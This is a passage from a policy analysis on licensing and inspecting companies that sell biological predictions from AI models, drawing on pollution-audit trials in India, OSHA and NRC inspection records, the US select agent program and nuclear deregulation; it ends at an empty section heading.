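The second stage depends on tests that mostly don't exist yet for biological models. Until they do, the law could require any company that meets the data or sales test to hold a provisional license, and lift that requirement if independent testers found little danger in its model. The prediction company would then be under supervision from the start, and would want its model tested as soon as possible. It would also want an easy test, so the regulator would have to choose the testers, and the fee the company pays for testing should not depend on the result.

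## Randomized trials of inspectors and auditors

Economists have tested what happens when polluting factories no longer choose or pay their own auditors, and other researchers have measured how inspections affect workplace injuries. Most of these studies relied on random assignment of the inspections or the new kind of auditor. Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, so simply comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones could make inspections look useless or even harmful. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

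### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Before the trial, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

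Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a new system that lasted two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
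3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at some of these factories, but did not use the readings to monitor or pay anyone.

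Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They tended to choose a number just below the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than a very low one. The table shows the share of readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
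| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the factory had not hired it. The reduction was therefore not simply due to better auditors choosing to work under the new system.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings lowers it to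 between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest measures on a factory just over the limit, but when its own inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. This fits the earlier formula for when compliance pays. Honest audits made detection more likely, which mattered most to factories facing a severe penalty. Better audits of the prediction company would therefore achieve little if the regulator never acted on the findings.

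### What an AI regulator could copy

The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately at random. They doubted that higher pay would have worked alone, because auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. The trial also doesn't show whether a regulator would get similar results by adopting only the central fund.

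The central lesson should still apply to AI companies, some of which already choose or pay their own evaluators. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, whether inspecting a chimney or an AI model. Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside audits have this problem, although they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

Repeating an assessor's work could be easier at the prediction company than at a factory. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second team could run the same tests on a saved version of the model or recheck a sample of customers. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, auditors earned it by matching the results of engineers, who used the same equipment and procedures. An AI evaluator might find a dangerous ability that the second team missed, and a bonus for agreement would penalize the evaluator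 who found it. The regulator could instead have a third team investigate any disagreement and pay for the findings it confirmed.

The Gujarat auditors spent about a day at a factory on each visit, but an AI evaluator might need weeks to understand the prediction company's records. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time. That would give evaluators and company staff more time to become friends, so the rechecks would matter even more. There may also be too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to help much, especially if several hope to work for the company later.

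The trial left some loopholes. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls just for that day. The prediction company could likewise apply its strictest customer checks during a planned visit and relax them afterward, unless the evaluator could examine the whole year's records. Each year, about 30% of the factories under the new system submitted no audit report, although the rules allowed the regulator to close an eligible factory for this. An AI license should treat a missing report as a violation in itself, because companies with more to hide have more reason not to submit one.

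Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, but described these figures as far from definitive. They warned that the effects might weaken after two years if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. Its rules assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for people preparing for civil service exams. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs repeat audits by regulators and a pooled fund, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. If the rules work less well than the trial did, the lack of these measures may be the reason.

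### When more inspections achieve little

In a second trial with an environmental regulator in India, the same economists studied the government's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers modelled how the regulator picked its targets. Half the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive 10. In the model, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Key figures in the model came from the trial, but the threefold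 advantage is a simulation result and is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits.

The draft license requires at least one inspection a year and lets inspectors make additional unannounced ones. The second trial supports this mixture, and suggests that a much higher minimum could waste inspectors' time on companies that were behaving well. But discretion worked in India because the regulator had some idea which factories were dirty, even though its information was poor. Selling a prediction to the wrong customer produces no visible pollution, so an AI inspector would need other clues, such as calls to a staff hotline or a sudden rise in sales of predictions about dangerous pathogens.

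Some random checks would still be worthwhile. If inspectors went only where they suspected a problem, the regulator would not learn how often violations occurred elsewhere. A regulator could also use its discretion to avoid inspecting a company it favored. With only a few licensees, choosing what to examine inside each company would matter more than choosing which companies to visit. Inspectors could examine the most suspicious customer files and a random sample of the others.

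### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, so researchers could study them without running their own trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected, all in high-injury industries.

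Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. The researchers measured injuries by counting claims, so some of the decline could come from workers reporting fewer of their injuries. But the cost of claims fell more than the number, which would not have happened if only minor claims had disappeared. Employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings and business survival did not detectably change.

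The study is weaker than a true randomized trial. The agency chose workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know exactly which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to match the inspected workplaces with similar ones. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* therefore rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate". It noted that the two groups had similar trends before the inspections, which makes another explanation less likely.

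Later research supports the main finding about injuries. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program that assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction. The same three people carried out both studies, but Li and Singleton (2019) also found that inspections reduced injuries, using a different method. OSHA targeted workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff, and *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* compares workplaces just above it with those just below. An earlier version of the paper (Li and Singleton 2017) reported the largest effect in manufacturing, so the effect may depend on the kind of hazard inspectors look for.

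Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose where to inspect. This agrees with the Indian result that well-chosen inspections achieve more than random ones. An AI regulator could not use machine learning to predict outbreaks, because it would have no record of past outbreaks to train a model on.

The finding about jobs is less encouraging for AI than it looks. A factory that puts a guard on a machine can keep selling the same product to the same customers, and it saves money if fewer workers get hurt. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. But the prediction company would lose sales to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people. Inspections could therefore make the company safer but reduce its profits, so it has more reason to resist them than a California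 employer had.

### Harms too rare to count

Researchers could measure the effect of OSHA's inspections because injuries were common. If the 2.4 injuries that an inspection prevented were 9% of the total, an average workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. A license for scientific AI is meant to prevent an event that may never have happened before, so its effect would be harder to measure.

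Suppose each licensed company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophic outbreak, and stricter inspections would halve that chance. A trial comparing stricter inspections with ordinary ones would need about 45,000 years of company operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With six licensees, three in each group, the trial would take about 15,000 years. Roughly 68 catastrophic outbreaks would occur in that time, and no government would continue the trial after the first.

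Ten years without an outbreak at any of the six companies would still be consistent with an annual risk of nearly 5% per company.

A trial could instead count smaller failures that happen often. The regulator could send undercover customers to the prediction company with false identities or invented research projects, and see whether extra inspections reduced the number who got through. With six companies, the regulator would have to vary the inspections within each company, for example by randomly assigning some sales teams to more frequent checks. It could also give the same model to evaluators hired by the company and evaluators chosen by the regulator, then compare their reports. Such trials could produce useful results within a year or two.

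It would be hard to judge what those results meant for the risk of an outbreak. In Gujarat, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose even though average pollution fell, so a regulator that counted only violations would have missed most of the benefit. With AI, a count of failures could make the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose stricter inspections cut the share of undercover customers who get through from 20% to 4%, a reduction of 80%. A determined attacker who could try 10 times, with the same chance each time, would still succeed about 34% of the time, down from 89%, a reduction of only about 60%. He might also learn from each refusal. To measure that risk, the undercover customers would have to be as persistent as he was and be allowed to change their story after every failure.

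## The inspection record at nuclear plants and select agent laboratories

An AI regulator could also learn from the inspection records of the nuclear and select agent regimes. The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant all year, while the select agent program sends inspectors to visit laboratories.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC first authorized resident inspectors in 1977. After the Three Mile Island accident two years later, it expanded the program so that at least two inspectors would live near each plant and work only there. They have an office on site and can go almost anywhere an employee can, including the control room. The company is not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector is coming.

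A resident inspector might spend a morning reading the overnight logs, sitting in on a planning meeting and watching a test of a backup pump. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) says this daily observation helps inspectors notice problems early and respond quickly to events. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit separately to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection.

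An inspector who sees the same engineers every day may come to trust them too much, so the NRC normally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. Its inspectors also may not own shares in nuclear power companies. Visiting specialists are another safeguard. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Bradley Crowell, one of the five commissioners who run the NRC, argued in March 2026 that people from outside the plant should keep reviewing how a company corrects its own problems, because they can judge it more objectively.

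A resident inspector at the prediction company could see things that are never recorded, such as a sales manager pressuring a colleague to approve a doubtful customer. Seven years would probably be too long for one inspector to stay, since many inspectors and employees might already know one another from earlier jobs. But each replacement would need time to learn the company's systems.

### From a finding to closer oversight

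Critics considered the NRC's old method of grading plants inconsistent, subjective and hard to follow. In 2000, the agency replaced it with the Reactor Oversight Process, which gives every plant the same basic program of inspections. Before the latest cuts, the program took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. When an inspector finds a problem, the process works like this:

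1. The inspector decides whether the problem is more than minor. The company must correct a minor problem, but the NRC does not record it as a finding.
2. The NRC judges how much a more serious problem matters to safety and gives it a color. Green means very low significance, White means low to moderate, Yellow means substantial and Red means high.
3. An "Action Matrix" combines the findings with data on the plant's performance, such as how often the reactor has shut down unexpectedly. A plant with only Green results gets the basic inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections and more attention from senior officials, and the worst can lead to a shutdown.

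The vast majority of findings are Green. In early 2026, the NRC made it harder for White findings to trigger stricter oversight. Several White findings together no longer move a plant from the second column of the matrix to the third. A White finding that the company discovers itself no longer counts in the matrix, although inspectors still follow it up. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the second change is meant to encourage companies to look for their own problems.

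The same approach could encourage the prediction company to report that it had sold answers to an impostor. But a company that was never penalized for mistakes it reported would have less reason to prevent them. An AI regulator could excuse a reported mistake the first time and count any repetition against the company.

A regulator would find it harder to grade the seriousness of a skipped identity check at an AI company than of a broken pump at a nuclear plant. Engineers can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the risk of an accident, but nobody can calculate how much one skipped check adds to the risk of an outbreak. The regulator would have to use rougher measures, such as how many dangerous questions the customer asked before the company noticed the mistake.

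### Better plants or fewer findings?

NRC staff reviewed the plants' performance since 2000 and found that the yearly number of "precursors", events or equipment failures that bring a plant closer to a serious accident, had fallen by about 60%. Reactors have had about half as many sudden shutdowns per year since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014.

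The shutdowns are the most trustworthy of these figures because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is watching. The count of findings depends partly on the NRC's own choices. The staff concede that some of the decline came from changes in how the agency grades security problems, though they attribute much of it to plant improvements that made equipment failures less dangerous. Inspection time also fell. Crowell points out that basic inspections peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year per site between 2007 and 2012, about 19% above the recent level, but that difference seems too small to explain a 70% fall by itself.

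The plants have therefore probably become safer, but it's much less clear how much the NRC's inspectors contributed. A company loses money whenever its reactor shuts down unexpectedly, so it would try to prevent this even without the NRC. The industry's own institute, INPO, inspects plants too.

Even inspectors stationed permanently at a plant can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel, although the NRC had resident inspectors there. Inspectors also catch problems that companies miss. An NRC employee interviewed for *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) said that some of these had been "significant safety findings". However, one case and one employee's recollection can't show what share of problems inspectors find.

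### Visiting the laboratories

The select agent regulations set no minimum number of government inspections, but in practice the program inspects a laboratory before registering it and usually again at each renewal, about every three years. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report at least one further visit between renewals, often without notice. Inspectors may also come when a laboratory adds a room or after an accident. They examine the building, read documents and interview staff, using checklists based on a standard laboratory safety manual.

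The Federal Select Agent Program conducted 196 inspections in 2024, according to its annual report. The CDC did 119 of them, APHIS did 24 and the two agencies did 53 together. That is less than one inspection for each of the 230 registered institutions, and some of the visits were to new applicants, so most registered laboratories had no government inspector on site for most of the year.

When the program schedules an inspection, its computer system can show the laboratory a preview of what the inspectors will assess. Although this helps well-meaning laboratories prepare, a careless one can use it to tidy up before the visit. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that an AI regulator could keep its checklists private or change them often. The prediction company would still need to know the rules, but not which customer files an inspector planned to open.

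The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking 19 business days on average, according to its summary for the year. It met its target of 30 business days for 88% of them, compared with 100% in each of the previous three years. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed a lapse in government funding that limited the program's work from October 1 to November 12. The summary doesn't give the number of inspections, but its figures imply about 169 if each inspection led to one report, which would be 14% fewer than in 2024.

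The program sent two laboratories urgent written notices in 2025, after an average of six business days. Inspectors tell a laboratory about a serious danger immediately, so the written notice doesn't have to delay the repair. But at the prediction company, somebody would first have to notice the danger. If the company's customer checks failed the day after a visit, it could sell dangerous answers for months before the next visit.

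### Eighteen refusals and no revocations

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people, about 0.4% of decisions, after the FBI's security risk assessments. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

| Reason for refusal in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States illegally | 7 |
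| Conviction for a serious crime | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Mental health adjudication | 1 |
| Under indictment for a serious crime | 1 |

The program did not refuse anyone for links to terrorism or a foreign power. The checks may discourage people with such links from applying, or they may fail to identify them, and the number of refusals doesn't show which.

Enforcement against institutions was also light. In 2024, the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one institution for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It told the FBI about 14 security matters, including nine reported losses of agents. One laboratory later recovered the missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping problems.

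Two institutions were following corrective action plans, one of them since 2020. These plans are voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one must normally fix its problems within 30 days or risk losing its registration. The program is therefore using the milder measures in something like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, backed by the threat of revocation. But four years is a long time to stay on a corrective plan, and the prediction company could release 16 new versions of its model in that time.

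The annual report cites the small number of compliance issues as evidence that most institutions comply. A small number supports that conclusion only if inspectors find most violations and act on the serious ones.

A single year without a revocation is weak evidence. The 10 suspensions and revocations from 2003 through 2016 average about 0.7 a year, and if they occurred independently at that rate, about half of all years would have none. The count of suspensions and revocations also leaves out laboratories that gave up their registrations, as 105 institutions did from 2015 to 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, but a laboratory in serious trouble might also prefer to leave quietly.

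The former CDC officials interviewed by Anderson-Samways and Acharya give some reason to think the program is strict. One said the program had shut down every maximum-containment laboratory where she knew of serious problems. Another said some applicants never win approval. These accounts help show what inspectors do when they find a serious problem, but not how many they miss.

Accident reports are encouraging too. In 2024, registered institutions reported 83 releases to the program, a term that includes needlesticks and spills. Sixty-nine people received medical checks or treatment, and no one became ill. Laboratories that report this many small accidents probably aren't hiding all the larger ones. But people have more reason to report an accident that might make them sick than a rule they broke on purpose. Confidential hotlines could reveal deliberate violations, but they have received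 no more than five reports in any year since 2015.

A regulator could estimate what its inspectors miss by sending a second team to the same laboratory without telling it what the first team found. Suppose the first team finds 10 problems and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If the second team's 8 problems are also 40% of all the problems, there are 20 in total. Together the teams found 14, so both missed about 6. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. An AI regulator could start using this method on customer files in its first year, long before it had any revocations to count.

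### Expertise, independence and money

Select agent inspectors mostly have the knowledge they need, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that inspectors need more continuing training. Their evidence is a 2017 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO also suggested learning from countries such as the United Kingdom, where outside experts give inspectors more advice. One of the former officials agreed, because inspectors often can't keep up with the newest research.

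Independence is a problem for both regulators. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture help run the select agent program, which also oversees their own laboratories. The GAO criticized this arrangement in the same audit. The NRC owns no reactors, but the White House budget office can now review its safety rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Nilsen that President Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, also said the country no longer had an independent nuclear regulator.

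The NRC has put licensing and inspection under the same managers. The agency expects this to improve coordination, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*. But a manager facing a licensing deadline could also be tempted to use an inspector for licensing work.

Fees from companies that hold nuclear licenses cover more than 80% of the NRC's budget, according to an opinion piece in Fierce Network. The select agent program depends on money from Congress, which is why its reports were late in 2025. Fees spare taxpayers the cost, but they don't protect a regulator from cuts. For 2027, the White House proposed reducing the NRC's budget by 8.1% and its workforce by 196 positions, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Funding for the inspector general, who audits the agency, would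 fall by 24.2%.

Fees can also influence a regulator's decisions. Trump's 2025 order enforces the NRC's new licensing deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can collect, so a slow review may cost it money. With only six AI licensees paying equal fees, revoking one license could cost the regulator a sixth of its fee income. By the same calculation, each of the 95 nuclear reactors would account for only about 1%. An AI law could remove the incentive to avoid revoking licenses by making the other licensees or the Treasury cover the lost fees.

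### What the NRC cut in 2026

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. In 2024, Congress had given the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. Two years later, the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000.

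Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that defends the smaller agency, quotes the GAO as saying that most of the people it interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews. But Crowell told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved the largest reduction in reactor inspections since the current process began. They approved a separate package for security in early April. The main changes are:

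- *Total hours.* The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the overall reduction in basic inspections at 38%, including changes from 2025 and the security package.
- *Engineering.* Inspectors had spent an average of 280 hours a year at each site on engineering inspections. The staff proposed 175 hours a year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, a cut of about 79%.
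- *How companies fix problems.* The staff wanted to abolish the team inspection of this subject. The commissioners kept it, but with two inspectors instead of four and a visit only every three years.
- *Emergency planning.* Three inspections that used to take place every year will take place every two years.
- *Minor findings.* Inspectors will record fewer problems of very low significance, although companies must still correct them.
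- *Security.* Morgan Lewis puts the reduction in security inspections at about 50%.

The NRC kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant and gave them some of the specialists' work. The 38% figure may understate the cut, because the staff calculated it before the commissioners changed the plan. The commissioners' engineering decision removes about 117 more hours a year. The team inspection they kept restores only 35, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*. Together, the two decisions would bring the cut to about 42%.

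NRC officials defend the cuts by pointing to the plants' improved performance. Jeremy Groom, who was acting head of the reactor office, said inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning produced few findings because companies had good practices. He may be right, but companies may also have kept up those practices because they expected an inspection.

Crowell voted for most of the staff's plan but wanted to keep a yearly engineering inspection. He warned that before Three Mile Island, the NRC had focused too much on licensing new plants and too little on those already running. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the cuts probably wouldn't lead to another major accident, but that inspectors might miss problems.

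The agency plans to finish assessing the effects of these changes by December 2028. Its own inspection findings will be hard to use for this, because fewer inspection hours and a higher threshold for recording problems will reduce the number of findings even if the plants get worse. Unexpected shutdowns and accident precursors will be better evidence, though both can take years to reveal a problem.

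The security changes also show that a legal minimum for how often inspections happen does not keep the regulator in charge of them. By law, each plant must have a security exercise at least every three years, in which mock attackers try to get past its defenses. The NRC kept that schedule, but Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that it will stop leading the exercises by 2028. Companies will run them instead while NRC inspectors watch. The AI equivalent would be to let the prediction company choose the undercover customers who test its identity checks. An AI law that required yearly inspections should therefore also specify who carries them out.

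### Inspectors for six AI companies

If the government licensed six AI companies and inspected each as thoroughly as the NRC inspected a two-reactor site before the cuts, the inspections would take 12,072 hours a year. If an inspector can spend 1,000 hours a year on direct inspection, with the rest going to preparation, reports, training and leave, the regulator would need about 12 inspectors.

| | Before the 2026 cuts | After a 38% cut |
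|---|---|---|
| Hours per company each year | 2,012 | 1,247 |
| Hours for six companies | 12,072 | 7,485 |
| Inspectors needed for those hours | 12 | 7 or 8 |
| Inspectors needed for two at each company | 12 | 12 |

In either case, the regulator would need at least 12 inspectors, because each company would have two resident inspectors. If visiting specialists did half of the original hours, the regulator would also need about six of them, for a total of 18. Managers, investigators and replacements for people on leave might raise this to 25. The regulator would need more people if it stationed inspectors at several offices or data centers for each company, and still more if it tested the models itself.

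The cost would be manageable. If each of the 25 people cost $400,000 a year, including salary, equipment and overhead, the total would be $10 million a year, or about $1.7 million for each company. That is about 3% of what the prediction company spends on research.

Finding qualified staff would be harder. They would need to know how to test a model, judge whether a question about a virus makes scientific sense, detect altered computer logs and recognize research projects invented by impostors. Few people could do all of this, and the companies being inspected would also want to hire those who understood both the models and the biology. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that governments may find it easier to hire life scientists, because public money already pays for much of their field and the salary gap is probably smaller.

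A small agency would also be vulnerable to resignations. The NRC lost 12.4% of its staff in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Freedom Bunker. At that rate, an agency of 25 would lose about three people a year. If only two of its staff could judge predictions about viruses, one resignation would leave a single person to do that work. The others could not easily take over if Crowell is right to doubt that limited training can prepare a specialist in one part of nuclear regulation to replace a specialist in another.

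The regulator could reduce the problem by dividing the work. Resident inspectors would check customer files, attend meetings and watch how staff handled refusals. This takes persistence and some technical knowledge, but not a doctorate in machine learning. The few specialists in models and viruses would move among all six companies. Congress would have to let the agency pay these specialists competitively, and the agency would have to use that power. The NRC had not used a similar power two years after receiving it.

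## Profit, compliance costs and market consolidation

Inspectors can't watch everything a licensed company does, so safety depends heavily on whether safe conduct is also profitable. The American nuclear industry provides something close to a test of this. Around 2000, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that had much more to gain from running them well, while the NRC continued to license and inspect every plant.

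### When reactors began to compete

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every American reactor. State regulators let them charge enough to cover their operating costs and earn a return on investments. If a reactor kept breaking down, the utility ran more expensive power stations instead and passed the cost on to its customers, so it lost very little. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies, which depended on selling electricity at market prices.

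Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used 40 years of monthly records to compare the change in output at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. They needed this comparison because output was rising across the industry. According to Longstreth and colleagues, American plants ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and had begun to run more than 90% of the time by 2000, when the sales had barely started. Davis and Wolfram found that the sales and the mergers that followed were associated with a further 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

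The new owners might have achieved this by postponing repairs or running reactors that they should have shut down. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman therefore made the same kind of comparison for several measures of safety. For example, if one type of accident fell by 30% at the reactors that changed hands and by 20% at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be the difference, 10 percentage points. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

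An early version of Davis and Wolfram's study gave a similar result for "scrams", the automatic shutdowns that protect a reactor when something goes wrong. Scrams became less frequent after the sales. The decrease could have been due to chance, but the data were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5%. Davis and Wolfram warned that scrams are a highly imperfect measure of safety.

This is fairly good evidence that a stronger profit motive did not make these reactors more dangerous in ordinary operation. But the reactors that changed hands were not a random sample, and they may have had more room for improvement. Severe accidents are also so rare that comparing about 100 reactors can't reveal a change in how often they happen. Most importantly, both groups kept their NRC licenses and resident inspectors throughout, so the studies can't show how a profit motive would affect safety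 without licensing.

### What an outage costs

Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. Davis and Wolfram's figures suggest how strong that reason is. At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical plant with two reactors produces $120,000 of electricity every hour. Fuel costs only $7 per megawatt-hour, and the company pays its staff whether or not the reactors are running, so shutting down the whole plant for a day costs it about $2.5 million in profit.

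The NRC's fines were small by comparison. *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the industry had paid $18.5 million in fines since 1987. A two-reactor plant would lose that much in about a week of downtime, or about two weeks if the fines are doubled to allow for inflation. A reactor owner would therefore have reason to maintain its equipment even if it expected the NRC to overlook a violation.

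The prediction company has no such reason to maintain its customer checks. If they stop working, it can keep selling predictions and may even sell more, because it no longer turns anyone away. It has more reason to prevent theft, since a stolen copy of the model could help a competitor. It would probably protect the model fairly well without a license, although it might spend too little to stop a foreign intelligence service. An inspector with limited time should therefore give more of it to the customer files than to the model's security.

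The draft license would require the company to stop answering questions about dangerous pathogens whenever its identity checks or query records fail, so that a failure would lose it money, much as an outage does for a reactor's owner. If those questions brought in $100 million a year, each day of interruption would cost about $274,000 in sales. But a reactor shutdown is impossible to hide because the reactor stops supplying the grid, whereas the prediction company could let its checks fail and keep selling, and nobody outside would know without access to its records.

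The government could also reward good safeguards directly. A health agency that bought predictions could pay more to a company that caught most of the undercover customers sent to test it. State regulators tried a version of this with reactors before the sales. From 1988, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California received a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour, and the plant then ran substantially more of the time. By the end of 1990, incentive schemes covered 60 reactors in 16 states, but Davis and Wolfram report that the schemes had mixed success. The schemes also paid for something a meter could record, and the quality of customer checks is much harder to measure.

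### The violations that inspectors missed

Violation counts are a poor way to compare companies unless they account for undetected violations. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to correct for this using more than 1,000 NRC inspections. He estimated which factors were associated with violations, which plants were most prone to them and how much detection rates varied.

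If one inspector records six violations at a typical plant and another records three, the second may be missing at least half of the violations at equally well-run plants, or may be just as thorough but inspecting better-run ones. Feinstein's statistical models allow for both possibilities. They also allow for violations that persist between inspections, such as a problem first reported in autumn that had existed, unnoticed, in the spring.

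An AI regulator would struggle to make this correction if the same two inspectors stayed at each company for years, because it could not tell whether a company with few violations was careful or had lenient inspectors. Moving inspectors among companies would help, even if they then knew each company less well.

Bizet (2017) found a related problem when he studied significant safety events at French nuclear plants. Closer local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more faithfully but did not make them take more care over safety. These results come from slides for a talk, so they deserve less weight than published findings. Still, they suggest that an AI regulator should expect reported incidents to rise when monitoring improves, and should not assume the rise means companies have become more dangerous.

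### What a nuclear license costs

In 1990, Congress told the NRC to recover at least 90% of its budget from the companies it served. The budget was just over $1 billion in 2010, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Even if reactor owners had paid all of it, the fees would have averaged about $10 million per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time sells about $470 million of electricity a year at the price Davis and Wolfram used, so the fees were at most about 2% of its sales.

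A plant's spending on compliance is harder to measure. A technician who tests a backup pump satisfies the NRC, but she may also prevent an outage that would cost her employer millions, so only part of her salary is a cost of regulation. In 1994, consultants hired by several utilities reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, which diverted effort from safety and raised the price of electricity. The utilities had an interest in this conclusion, but the NRC's inspector general confirmed some of the criticisms a year later.

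Delay can be more expensive than fees, because a company has to pay its lenders and staff while it waits. The average time to get a reactor construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that reactors with longer license reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The reviews may have improved the reactors, but the plants that waited longest may also have been safer for other reasons.

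### What the select agent rules cost

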